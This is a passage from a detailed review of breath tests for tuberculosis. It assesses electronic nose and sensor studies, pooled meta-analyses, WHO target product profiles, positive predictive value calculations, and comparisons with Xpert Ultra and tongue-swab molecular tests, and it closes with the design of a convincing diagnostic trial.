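| Paraguay, 2023 | Other hospital patients | 52% | 36% | 88 |
| India | Other clinic patients | 96% | 91% | 187 |

Except in the Indian study, results with ill controls were worse than the three best results with healthy or mostly stable controls. The Indonesian comparison is especially useful because it used the same device, classifier and TB patients with both healthy and ill controls. A gap as large as the one between its two results would arise by chance about one time in 30.

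Part of the fall is probably due to overfitting rather than recruitment, because the two lowest sums also come from the only large tests on people who were not in the classifier's training data. Saktiawati and colleagues had compared seven combinations of sensors and several network designs and kept the best, which would have inflated the training result. Both research groups believe that more training data would help. It might, but the Paraguayan network was trained on 137 people and still did no better than guessing.

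### A sensor for one compound

Jeppson, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of Electrochemical Sensing and Machine Learning to Detect Tuberculosis*, looked for methyl nicotinate in breath, whereas an electronic nose responds to nearly everything in it. Most *M. tuberculosis* strains release this compound in culture, and other mycobacteria apparently do not. They tested 57 adults in Kampala, Uganda, who had coughed for at least two weeks. Xpert Ultra and culture found TB in 42 of them and not in the other 15.

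Each participant filled a ten-litre bag, and a pump drew the breath through a solution of copper chloride and salt. The researchers put a drop of the solution on a disposable electrode and raised the voltage in small steps and pulses, a method called square wave voltammetry. Copper ions gain or lose electrons at certain voltages, which produces peaks in the current. Methyl nicotinate binds to copper and changes the peaks. The team gave the heights of three peaks and a small "shoulder" to an XGBoost classifier, which had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 100% on the test set.

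The 100% specificity is based on only four people. The reported percentages fit only one division of the 57 participants: 39 for training and 18 for testing (14 with TB and four without). The classifier detected TB in ten of the 14 people who had it and correctly ruled it out in all four who did not.

The uncertainty is easy to calculate when a test makes no errors. If the true specificity is s, the chance of clearing all n people is sⁿ. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of s at which this would happen 2.5% of the time:

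s = 0.025^(1/n)

The test set included only four people without TB, and all four tested negative. This puts the lower confidence limit for specificity at 39.8%, as Jeppson and colleagues report, so the true specificity could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Even if all 15 people without TB had been in the test set and had tested negative, the lower limit would have been only 78%. Raising it to 90% would take 36 people with no false positives. In training, the classifier gave one false positive among 11 people without TB.

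The sensitivity is uncertain too, with an exact interval from 42% to 92%. The overall accuracy was 78%, the same as if all 18 people had been diagnosed with TB. The AUC of 0.96 is more promising. The classifier ranked the TB patient above the person without TB in 54 of the 56 possible pairs, but every pair includes one of the same four people without TB.

It is also unclear whether the sensor was detecting methyl nicotinate. To learn what signal to look for, the researchers added the compound to solutions of healthy breath at a concentration of 0.1 millimoles per litre. A ten-litre bag of breath would need about 37 parts per billion of methyl nicotinate to produce that concentration in a single 150-microlitre drop, even if the drop captured all of it. That would be a lot for a compound of this kind in breath, and the team pumped the breath through more liquid than one drop, so the breath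 would have needed to contain even more. In the prepared samples, methyl nicotinate mainly lowered the shoulder and the second peak, whereas the classifier relied most on the first peak. Breath contains other substances that bind copper, such as ammonia, so the classifier may have used one of those. Testing some of the patients' samples with GC-MS would show whether they contained methyl nicotinate.

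### Devices on sale and in trials

Jeppson and colleagues describe electronic noses as expensive, and say their own instrument costs under $50 and each test a few dollars. Makers of electronic noses have also promised low prices. In an early SciDev.Net article, Haq reported that DiagNose, the commercial version of the Bangladesh prototype, would bring the cost of a TB test below $10. Jeppson and colleagues found no sign that DiagNose had been developed further by 2024.

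Another company, Noze, has a hand-held device with nearly the same name, Diagnoze. *Noze tracks down TB with new grant* (Boyle, 2024) reports that the company won a grant for its work on TB in March 2024. The grant shows interest in the device but is not evidence that it is accurate. ICT&health's *AI tools set to transform global tuberculosis detection* reports that the AveloMask system, which includes the breath mask from the Shenzhen group's treatment study, tracked recovery more sensitively than sputum culture or X-rays. That claim comes from the system's developers, and following known patients is easier than finding new ones.

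Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia has built an electronic nose for screening in remote areas. In *The potential of an electronic nose (e-Nose) as a screening tool* (2021), Saktiawati, Triyana and colleagues describe a first phase of training it on TB patients and healthy people. The status of the university's registry entry for the trial, *eNose-TB*, changed from "active, not recruiting" to "unknown" in August 2026. *Optimization of gas sensor array in electronic nose* (2025) reports that an SVM using only two gas sensors separated TB patients from healthy people with more than 98% accuracy. Older studies with healthy controls also reported similarly high figures at first.

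A Swedish device called THOR captures TB DNA from exhaled droplets instead of measuring VOCs. HospiMedica's *New Device Detects Tuberculosis DNA Directly in Exhaled Air* reports a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 77%. The DNA can only have come from the bacterium, but 30% of samples from the clinic's surroundings also contained it, so it does not always come from the person being tested.

FIND, a non-profit organisation that evaluates diagnostic tests, planned to test two commercial devices, the Aeonose and the TB Breathalyser, independently of their manufacturers. The study, *Performance Evaluation of TB Breath- and Cough-testing Platforms*, was registered in 2017 and was to have 360 adults with symptoms and no recent TB treatment try both devices in random order. The registry now lists its status as unknown, and no results appear to have been published.

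## What the pooled evidence means for use in a clinic

Most breath studies are too small to measure accuracy precisely. A meta-analysis reduces the random error by combining several studies into one estimate. *Diagnosis of tuberculosis through breath test* (Saktiawati, Putera and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of electronic noses and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 93% each. These figures are much better than most of the results in people with symptoms because of which studies were pooled.

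### The 2019 meta-analysis

The researchers found 14 breath studies with 1,715 participants. The pooled figures come from only the six that tested electronic noses, which had at most 776 participants. The other eight used devices too different for their results to be pooled.

| Country | People without TB | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Healthy people and clinic patients | 75% | 87% | Training group, leave-one-out |
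| South Africa | Healthy people and people who tested negative | 90% | 93% | New people |
| Egypt | Healthy people | 100% | 98% | Apparently everyone, including the training group |
| Botswana | Healthy people | 94% | 90% | Training group, leave-one-out |
| Paraguay, 2017 | Healthy people, asthma or COPD | 88% | 92% | Training group |
| Venezuela | Other causes of fluid around the lungs | 88% | 94% | Training group |

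The Bangladesh figures are the more favorable ones that the Dhaka team got after removing eleven people from its analysis. The Venezuelan study concerned TB of the membrane around the lungs, a different form of the disease. The South African study, by Nakhleh and colleagues, is the best evidence for electronic noses in the table because it tested new people and did not rely only on healthy controls. But the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 68% to 99%, which is consistent with a test set of only about 20 TB patients.

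Saktiawati and colleagues report no heterogeneity, meaning that the six studies differed no more than chance would explain. They measured this with I², which estimates the share of the variation between studies that is not due to chance. I² was 0%, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0% to 100%, which covers every possible value. The sensitivities suggest real differences. The Bangladesh device detected 26 of 34 tuberculosis patients and the Egyptian one detected all 67, a gap that chance would produce about once in 10,000 comparisons. Comparing the two most extreme of the six results makes a large gap more likely, but not nearly enough to explain this one.

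Saktiawati and colleagues rated the evidence as low to moderate in strength. Nine of the 14 studies had a case-control design, only six kept the people running the breath test properly unaware of the diagnosis, and only seven included people with other lung diseases. The researchers gave the case-control studies a medium risk of bias in how they chose patients, because pilot studies commonly use this design. That seems too lenient, since common use doesn't make a design less biased. Two of the five researchers had received in-kind support from The eNose Company for another study.

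Among the eight studies outside the pool, sensitivity ranged from 62% to 100% and specificity from 11% to 84%. The 11% came from a test in Mali that used oral urea. It gave a positive result in 32 of 36 healthy people, probably because so many people carry *H. pylori*.

### The 2026 scoping review

Adão‐Araújo and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2025 and included 19. They did not calculate a pooled accuracy, because the studies differed too much in design and analysis. Reported sensitivities ranged from 52% to 98.5% and specificities from 36% to 100%. Only four of the 19 studies tested their classifier on an independent group of people. Nine used internal methods such as cross-validation, and six reported no validation.

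The review's main contribution is a comparison with WHO's requirements. Ten of the 19 studies tested a device that a clinic without a laboratory could use. Eight of those ten reached the minimum sensitivity of 75%, but only the Egyptian study also had a specificity above 98%.

In the only study to pass, the device misclassified one of 123 people. The 2019 review's figures imply that this person was healthy, while the 2026 review's figures imply that they had TB. The Egyptian team trained its neural network on 60% of the participants and kept 15%, or about 18 people, for validation. But the confidence intervals in both reviews match a sample of all 123 people, so most of the near-perfect score probably comes from people the network was trained on. The team also excluded anyone with previous TB, latent TB, chronic bronchitis or another illness. The device did not give a result within two hours,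 the limit that Adão‐Araújo and colleagues applied.

Nur Hazlinda, Roza and Izzuna reviewed the same field for Malaysia's health ministry in *Breath test for tuberculosis* (2024). They looked for studies of whether breath testing for TB would be worth its cost and found none.

### Why pooling cannot remove bias

A study's result is the true value plus random error and bias. Averaging many studies tends to cancel the random errors, because they go in both directions, but a bias that shifts most of the studies in the same direction stays in the average.

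Suppose an electronic nose has a specificity of 93% in healthy people but only 70% in people with a cough. A study with 50 healthy controls would give an estimate of about 93%, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. Pooling 20 such studies would narrow the margin to less than two points, but the estimate would still be 23 points too high for a clinic that tests people with a cough. A test for heterogeneity would not reveal this error, because the studies would all have similar results.

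Pooling is also a problem because the six studies tested different electronic noses. The devices had three, eight, ten or twelve sensors made from different materials, and each team trained its own classifier. The pooled sensitivity therefore does not describe any one device a clinic could buy, whereas an average over trials of a new drug describes that drug, because its chemical formula is the same in every trial. *Reimagining the status quo*, a review of sputum-free TB tests, notes alongside the pooled figures that individual products have had little evaluation.

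With more studies, researchers could pool those with ill controls separately. The search for the 2019 meta-analysis ended in January 2019, just too early to include Saktiawati's own Indonesian study, which had a specificity of 42%. The later studies in Paraguay and Kenya also had specificities of about 40%. Pooling these three would give a specificity well below 93% and closer to what a clinic would see.

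### WHO's targets

WHO publishes target product profiles, which set out minimum requirements for the accuracy, speed and price of new tests. Two of them apply to breath tests: *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) and *Target product profiles for tuberculosis diagnosis and detection of drug resistance* (2024). The table lists their minimum requirements, which for diagnosis are those for samples other than sputum.

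| Use | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time | Price per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening with one test | 90% | 80% | Under 30 minutes | $3 |
| Screening with two tests in a row | 90% | 60% | Under 30 minutes | $2 |
| Screening in places other tests cannot reach | 60% | 98% | Under 30 minutes | $2 |
| Diagnosis with a portable instrument | 75% | Over 98% | Under 60 minutes | $6 |
| Diagnosis with no instrument | 65% | Over 98% | Under 60 minutes | $4 |

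Clinicians use a screening test to decide who needs a diagnostic test, and the diagnostic result to decide who needs treatment. WHO's 2014 profiles treated triage tests as a separate category and required at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. WHO has since merged triage into screening, and it also says that anyone with signs or symptoms of TB should go straight to a diagnostic test. Developers most often propose breath tests for sorting people who come to a clinic with a cough, and this guidance removes that role. Clinics that lack molecular tests might still use a breath test this way to make up for the shortage.

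WHO derived the minimum figures for screening from a model. They are meant to ensure that, where 1% of the population has TB, screening finds at least 60% of the people with the disease (50% for the third kind of test) and at least 5% of those it sends for diagnosis have it.

Several breath tests have exceeded 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They include the ion mobility device in India, the quartz-crystal devices in Botswana and Cameroon, and the Shenzhen mass spectrometer, which is too large and expensive for screening. But none of the studies of these tests screened a general population. In national surveys, about half of the people found to have TB report no symptoms, whereas nearly all the patients in breath studies were ill enough to seek care. People with earlier disease may well exhale less of whatever the devices detect.

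Testing against healthy controls is less of a problem for a screening programme than for a clinic, because most people screened are healthy. A breath test could therefore have better specificity in a village than in a chest hospital, but its sensitivity would probably be worse.

The two-test approach, which WHO modelled with a chest X-ray as the other test, is the easiest target for a breath test to reach because it requires a specificity of only 60%. Even so, the Aeonose in Indonesia and Paraguay and the Kenyan device fell short on both sensitivity and specificity.

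No breath test has convincingly shown a specificity above 98%, which both diagnosis and the third kind of screening require. Even with no false positives, a study needs 183 people without TB for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 98%, and the Egyptian study had 56.

Adão‐Araújo and colleagues describe their comparison as one for screening tests, but they used thresholds from the diagnostic profile. WHO published the screening profile in August 2025, two months after their search. By the screening profile's standards, more of the ten devices would pass on specificity and fewer on sensitivity.

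### What a positive result means for 1,000 people

A nurse with a positive result in hand needs to know the chance that this patient has TB. This is the positive predictive value, another name for precision, and it depends on how common the disease is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Here, s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity, and p is the share of people who have TB. The table shows how a test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would perform in two groups of 1,000 people. The first could be people with a long-lasting cough, and the second could be a community where TB is very common.

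| | 10% have TB | 1% have TB |
|---|---|---|
| TB patients who test positive | 90 | 9 |
| TB patients who test negative | 10 | 1 |
| Others who test positive | 270 | 297 |
| Others who test negative | 630 | 693 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 25% | 2.9% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 98.4% | 99.9% |

In the first group, 360 people test positive and 90 of them have TB. In the second, the test is just as accurate, but only nine of the 306 people who test positive have TB. Healthy people outnumber patients 99 to one in this group, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false positives than true ones.

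Such a test would be a poor basis for treatment. If the clinic treated everyone who tested positive in the first group, three people without TB would take months of antibiotics for every one who needed them. Some would suffer side effects such as liver damage, and doctors might stop looking for the real cause of the cough, such as pneumonia or cancer. In the second group, 33 people would take the drugs unnecessarily for every person with TB. The breath test also wouldn't reliably show which drugs would work.

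It could still be useful for deciding who gets a better test. Suppose the clinic in the first example gives Xpert Ultra only to the 360 people who tested positive on breath. Ultra detects 91% of TB cases and gives a false positive in 5% of people without TB. If the two tests make their errors independently, the results are as follows:

| | Ultra for everyone | Breath test, then Ultra |
|---|---|---|
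| Ultra cartridges used | 1,000 | 360 |
| TB patients found | 91 | 82 |
| People wrongly diagnosed with TB | 47 | 14 |

The clinic uses 640 fewer cartridges and makes 33 fewer false diagnoses, but it misses nine more patients (fewer if both tests tend to miss the same people). If the spare cartridges go to clinics that had none, the health service may find more patients overall. If there was no shortage, the clinic saves money but sends nine more people home with untreated TB.

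According to WHO, an Ultra cartridge costs $7.97, so 640 cartridges cost about $5,100, or $5.10 for each of 1,000 breath tests. A breath test used before the molecular test would save no money if it cost more than this. The limit falls as molecular tests get cheaper, to $2.30 for a molecular test that costs $3.60.

All of this assumes a better breath test than most that researchers have tried on people with symptoms. In the Indonesian patients whose diagnoses the team had kept hidden, sensitivity was 65% and specificity 40%. If 100 of 1,000 people had TB, such a test would be positive for 605 of them, and 65 of those would have the disease. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of TB only from 10% to about 11%.

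If a test matched the pooled sensitivity and specificity of 93% each, 60% of its positive results would be correct when 10% of the people tested have TB, and 12% when 1% do. The same would apply to the Botswana classifier if its 93% accuracy held for both sensitivity and specificity. These false positives show why WHO asks for a specificity above 98% from a diagnostic test. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%, 81% of positive results would be correct when 10% of the people tested have TB.

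### Breath tests and their rivals

Xpert Ultra is the standard for judging a breath test where a clinic has Ultra and the patient can cough up sputum. *Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra assay for pulmonary tuberculosis and rifampicin resistance* reports a sensitivity of 88% in people with HIV and 81% in people whose sputum smear is negative. Specificity falls to 86% in people who have had TB before, probably in part because the test also picks up DNA from dead bacteria. Ultra's overall specificity of 95% is below WHO's target for new tests, so a breath test that narrowly missed the target could still be about as specific as Ultra. Ultra also detects 96% of rifampicin-resistant cases, with a specificity of 98%, and no breath test detects resistance nearly as well.

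The more serious competitors are the new molecular tests that run beside the patient. WHO (2026) says they cost less than half as much as many existing molecular tests. The first product, from the Chinese company Pluslife, tests a sputum or tongue swab. A health worker puts the swab in a tube of liquid, and a small heater breaks the bacteria open. The worker squeezes drops of the liquid onto a test card, and a second device copies and detects the DNA. According to MSF's *Near point-of-care tests for tuberculosis* (2026), the two devices cost $335 together and each card costs $3.60. The devices can run on batteries.

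WHO pooled six studies of tongue swabs, with 3,335 participants in ten countries, and found a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 99%. Sensitivity on sputum swabs was 85%. These studies tested people who had TB symptoms or had screened positive, so their results, unlike many breath results, do not depend on healthy controls.

| Test | Sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time to result | Cost |
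|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xpert Ultra | Sputum | 91% | 95% | Under 2 hours | $7.97 a cartridge |
| Near-patient molecular test | Sputum swab | 85% | 98% | About 30 minutes | $3.60 a card |
| Near-patient molecular test | Tongue swab | 76% | 99% | About 30 minutes | $3.60 a card |
| Chest X-ray | None | 85% | 70% | Minutes | Expensive machine, low cost per image |
| Electronic nose, people with symptoms | Breath | 52–86% | 36–42% | Minutes to weeks | Not established |

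The range for electronic noses comes from the Indonesian, Paraguayan and Kenyan studies. The Indian ion mobility device did far better, at 96% and 91%, and would be more sensitive than tongue swabs if other hospitals got the same result.

Tongue swabs miss a quarter of cases, but a less sensitive test can find more patients if more people can take it. Saktiawati and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of people with suspected TB have trouble producing good sputum. Of 100 people with TB, Ultra would then find about 61 of the 67 who can produce a sample. Swabbing the tongues of the other 33 would find about 25 more. To improve on this, a breath test would have to find more of those 33 people than the swab does, or find the eight that the swab misses. The swab may miss more than eight, because most people in the swab studies could produce sputum, and those who cannot may have fewer bacteria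 on their tongues.

Tongue swabs leave a clearer gap in children, whom WHO's recommendation on the swabs does not cover because there were no data. In adults and adolescents with HIV, the swabs detected only 69% of cases. A breath test based on the body's response to infection would not necessarily need many bacteria, so it has most to offer in both groups, but researchers have tested it very little in either.

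Chest X-rays are an alternative to breath tests for screening. Software can score an image for signs of TB, so a mobile team no longer needs a radiologist. WHO recommends using such software for people aged 15 and over. In its modelling, WHO assumed that X-rays have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70% in people already screened for symptoms. X-rays can show lung damage in people who feel well, but they also show scars from old TB. An X-ray machine costs tens of thousands of dollars and requires trained staff, so a cheap breath sensor with the same accuracy would be an advance, especially for house-to-house screening.

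Cough analysis would be even cheaper. A phone records the patient's cough and a classifier looks for patterns in the sound, so the test needs no physical sample or disposable supplies. Cough research has much the same problems as breath research. Background noise, like the air, can differ between a TB ward and a general clinic, and a classifier can learn the recording conditions instead of the disease. Some cough tools also use the patient's age, sex and symptoms, which makes it hard to tell how much the sound contributes. WHO counts both exhaled breath and recorded sounds as acceptable kinds of sample for a screening test, but the tests it recommends use neither. They are chest X-rays, molecular tests and, for people with HIV, a blood test for inflammation.

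### How rapid a breath test is

It is fairer to compare the speed of a breath test with Ultra, which takes two hours, or a swab test, which takes half an hour, than with culture. Any breath test is faster than culture, but few clinics that have a molecular test wait for a culture before they start treatment.

The Botswana method is slower than the swab. Its 50-minute GC-MS run exceeds WHO's 30-minute limit for screening, and the bag of breath first has to reach a laboratory. Even if the run were cut to 30 minutes, the instrument would test no more people in a day than one $335 set of swab equipment, which can be used in the room with the patient.

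Direct mass spectrometry and breathing into an Aeonose, an electronic nose, each take about five minutes. In the studies that Saktiawati and colleagues reviewed, however, clinics had to send the electronic nose's data to the manufacturer for analysis, and results took days or weeks. If the manufacturer finalized its classifier and installed it on the device, results could be ready in seconds.

For a person with TB, the time until treatment starts is what matters. A breath test used for screening adds minutes to the time taken by the diagnostic test that follows. It saves time only for people who test negative, and for the clinic if it shortens the queue for the molecular test.

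### The trial a breath test would need

In a convincing trial, the developers would fix the classifier, the software version and the cut-off before the first participant arrived, and deposit a copy with someone outside the company. They could not retrain the classifier halfway through or choose the best of several versions at the end. The device would display its result in the clinic.

The researchers would then enrol everyone who came to the participating clinics with a cough that suggested TB, in the order they arrived. They would have to include smokers, former TB patients, people with HIV and people already taking ordinary antibiotics, because earlier studies left out or misclassified these groups. Each participant would give a breath sample before the diagnosis was known and before taking any TB drugs. The breath test staff and the laboratory staff would not see each other's results.

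Every participant would need the same reference test, preferably liquid culture of two sputum samples. A trial that excluded people who can't produce sputum would leave out the people the breath test is for. Researchers could follow the health of anyone who can't give a sample, even with help, for six months and report their results separately. Follow-up would also show how many people with a positive breath test and a negative culture later turn out to have TB.

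The size of the trial depends mainly on how many TB patients must be included. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, the researchers would need about 140. If one participant in ten has TB, they would have to enroll about 1,400 people. The 1,260 without TB would be enough to measure a specificity of 70% to within 2.5 points. A trial of this size is realistic, since two of the tongue-swab studies that MSF lists had more than 1,000 participants each, and one of them covered India, Uganda and Vietnam.

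The trial would also need several sites, each with its own unit of the device. Each site would have to enrol people with and without TB, or the classifier could appear to detect TB by distinguishing between sites. With five sites, each would have about 28 TB patients, so the sensitivity measured at each site would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. That many patients would be enough to identify a site where the test fails badly, as the COPD classifier did at a second campus, but not to detect a small drop in sensitivity.

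The researchers should also give every participant an Ultra test and a tongue swab. They could then count the patients whom the breath test detects but the swab misses, which matters more to a health service than the accuracy of the breath test alone. They should report how many tests fail or can't be read, because omitting these makes the device look better than it is. WHO's limit for a diagnostic test is 5%.

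This trial would include too few drug-resistant cases to show whether a breath test can detect resistance. Only about 3.5% of new TB cases worldwide are resistant to rifampicin, so finding 100 of them would take nearly 3,000 TB patients and almost 30,000 people with a cough. A more practical study would enrol people whose Ultra test has just found TB, some with rifampicin resistance and some without, and collect their breath before they start treatment or enter a ward. All of them would have TB and be at the same stage of care, which would remove the main confounders in the Botswana comparison.

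Even an accurate breath test may not help patients. When WHO assessed the swab tests, it also commissioned reviews of their effect on patients, their cost and how practical they were to use. The best evidence of a breath test's effect on patients would come from randomly assigning clinics to add the test or continue as before. Researchers would compare how many people in each group started the right treatment within, say, two weeks, and how many took TB drugs they did not need.
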